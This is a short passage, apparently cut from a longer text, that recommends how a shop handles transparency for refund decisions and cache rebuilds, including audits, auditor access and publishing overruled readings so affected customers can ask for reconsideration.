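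For refunds, edited summaries plus an audit seem best. Customers can use the summary to dispute a reading, and the auditor can check it against the full entry. For cache rebuilds, the accountants and an auditor should have access, since hardly anyone else could tell whether a reading was wrong. Whichever level the shop chooses, it should publish overruled readings with the current ones and clearly mark which were overruled. Customers who lost under an old reading could then ask the shop to reconsider their cases.
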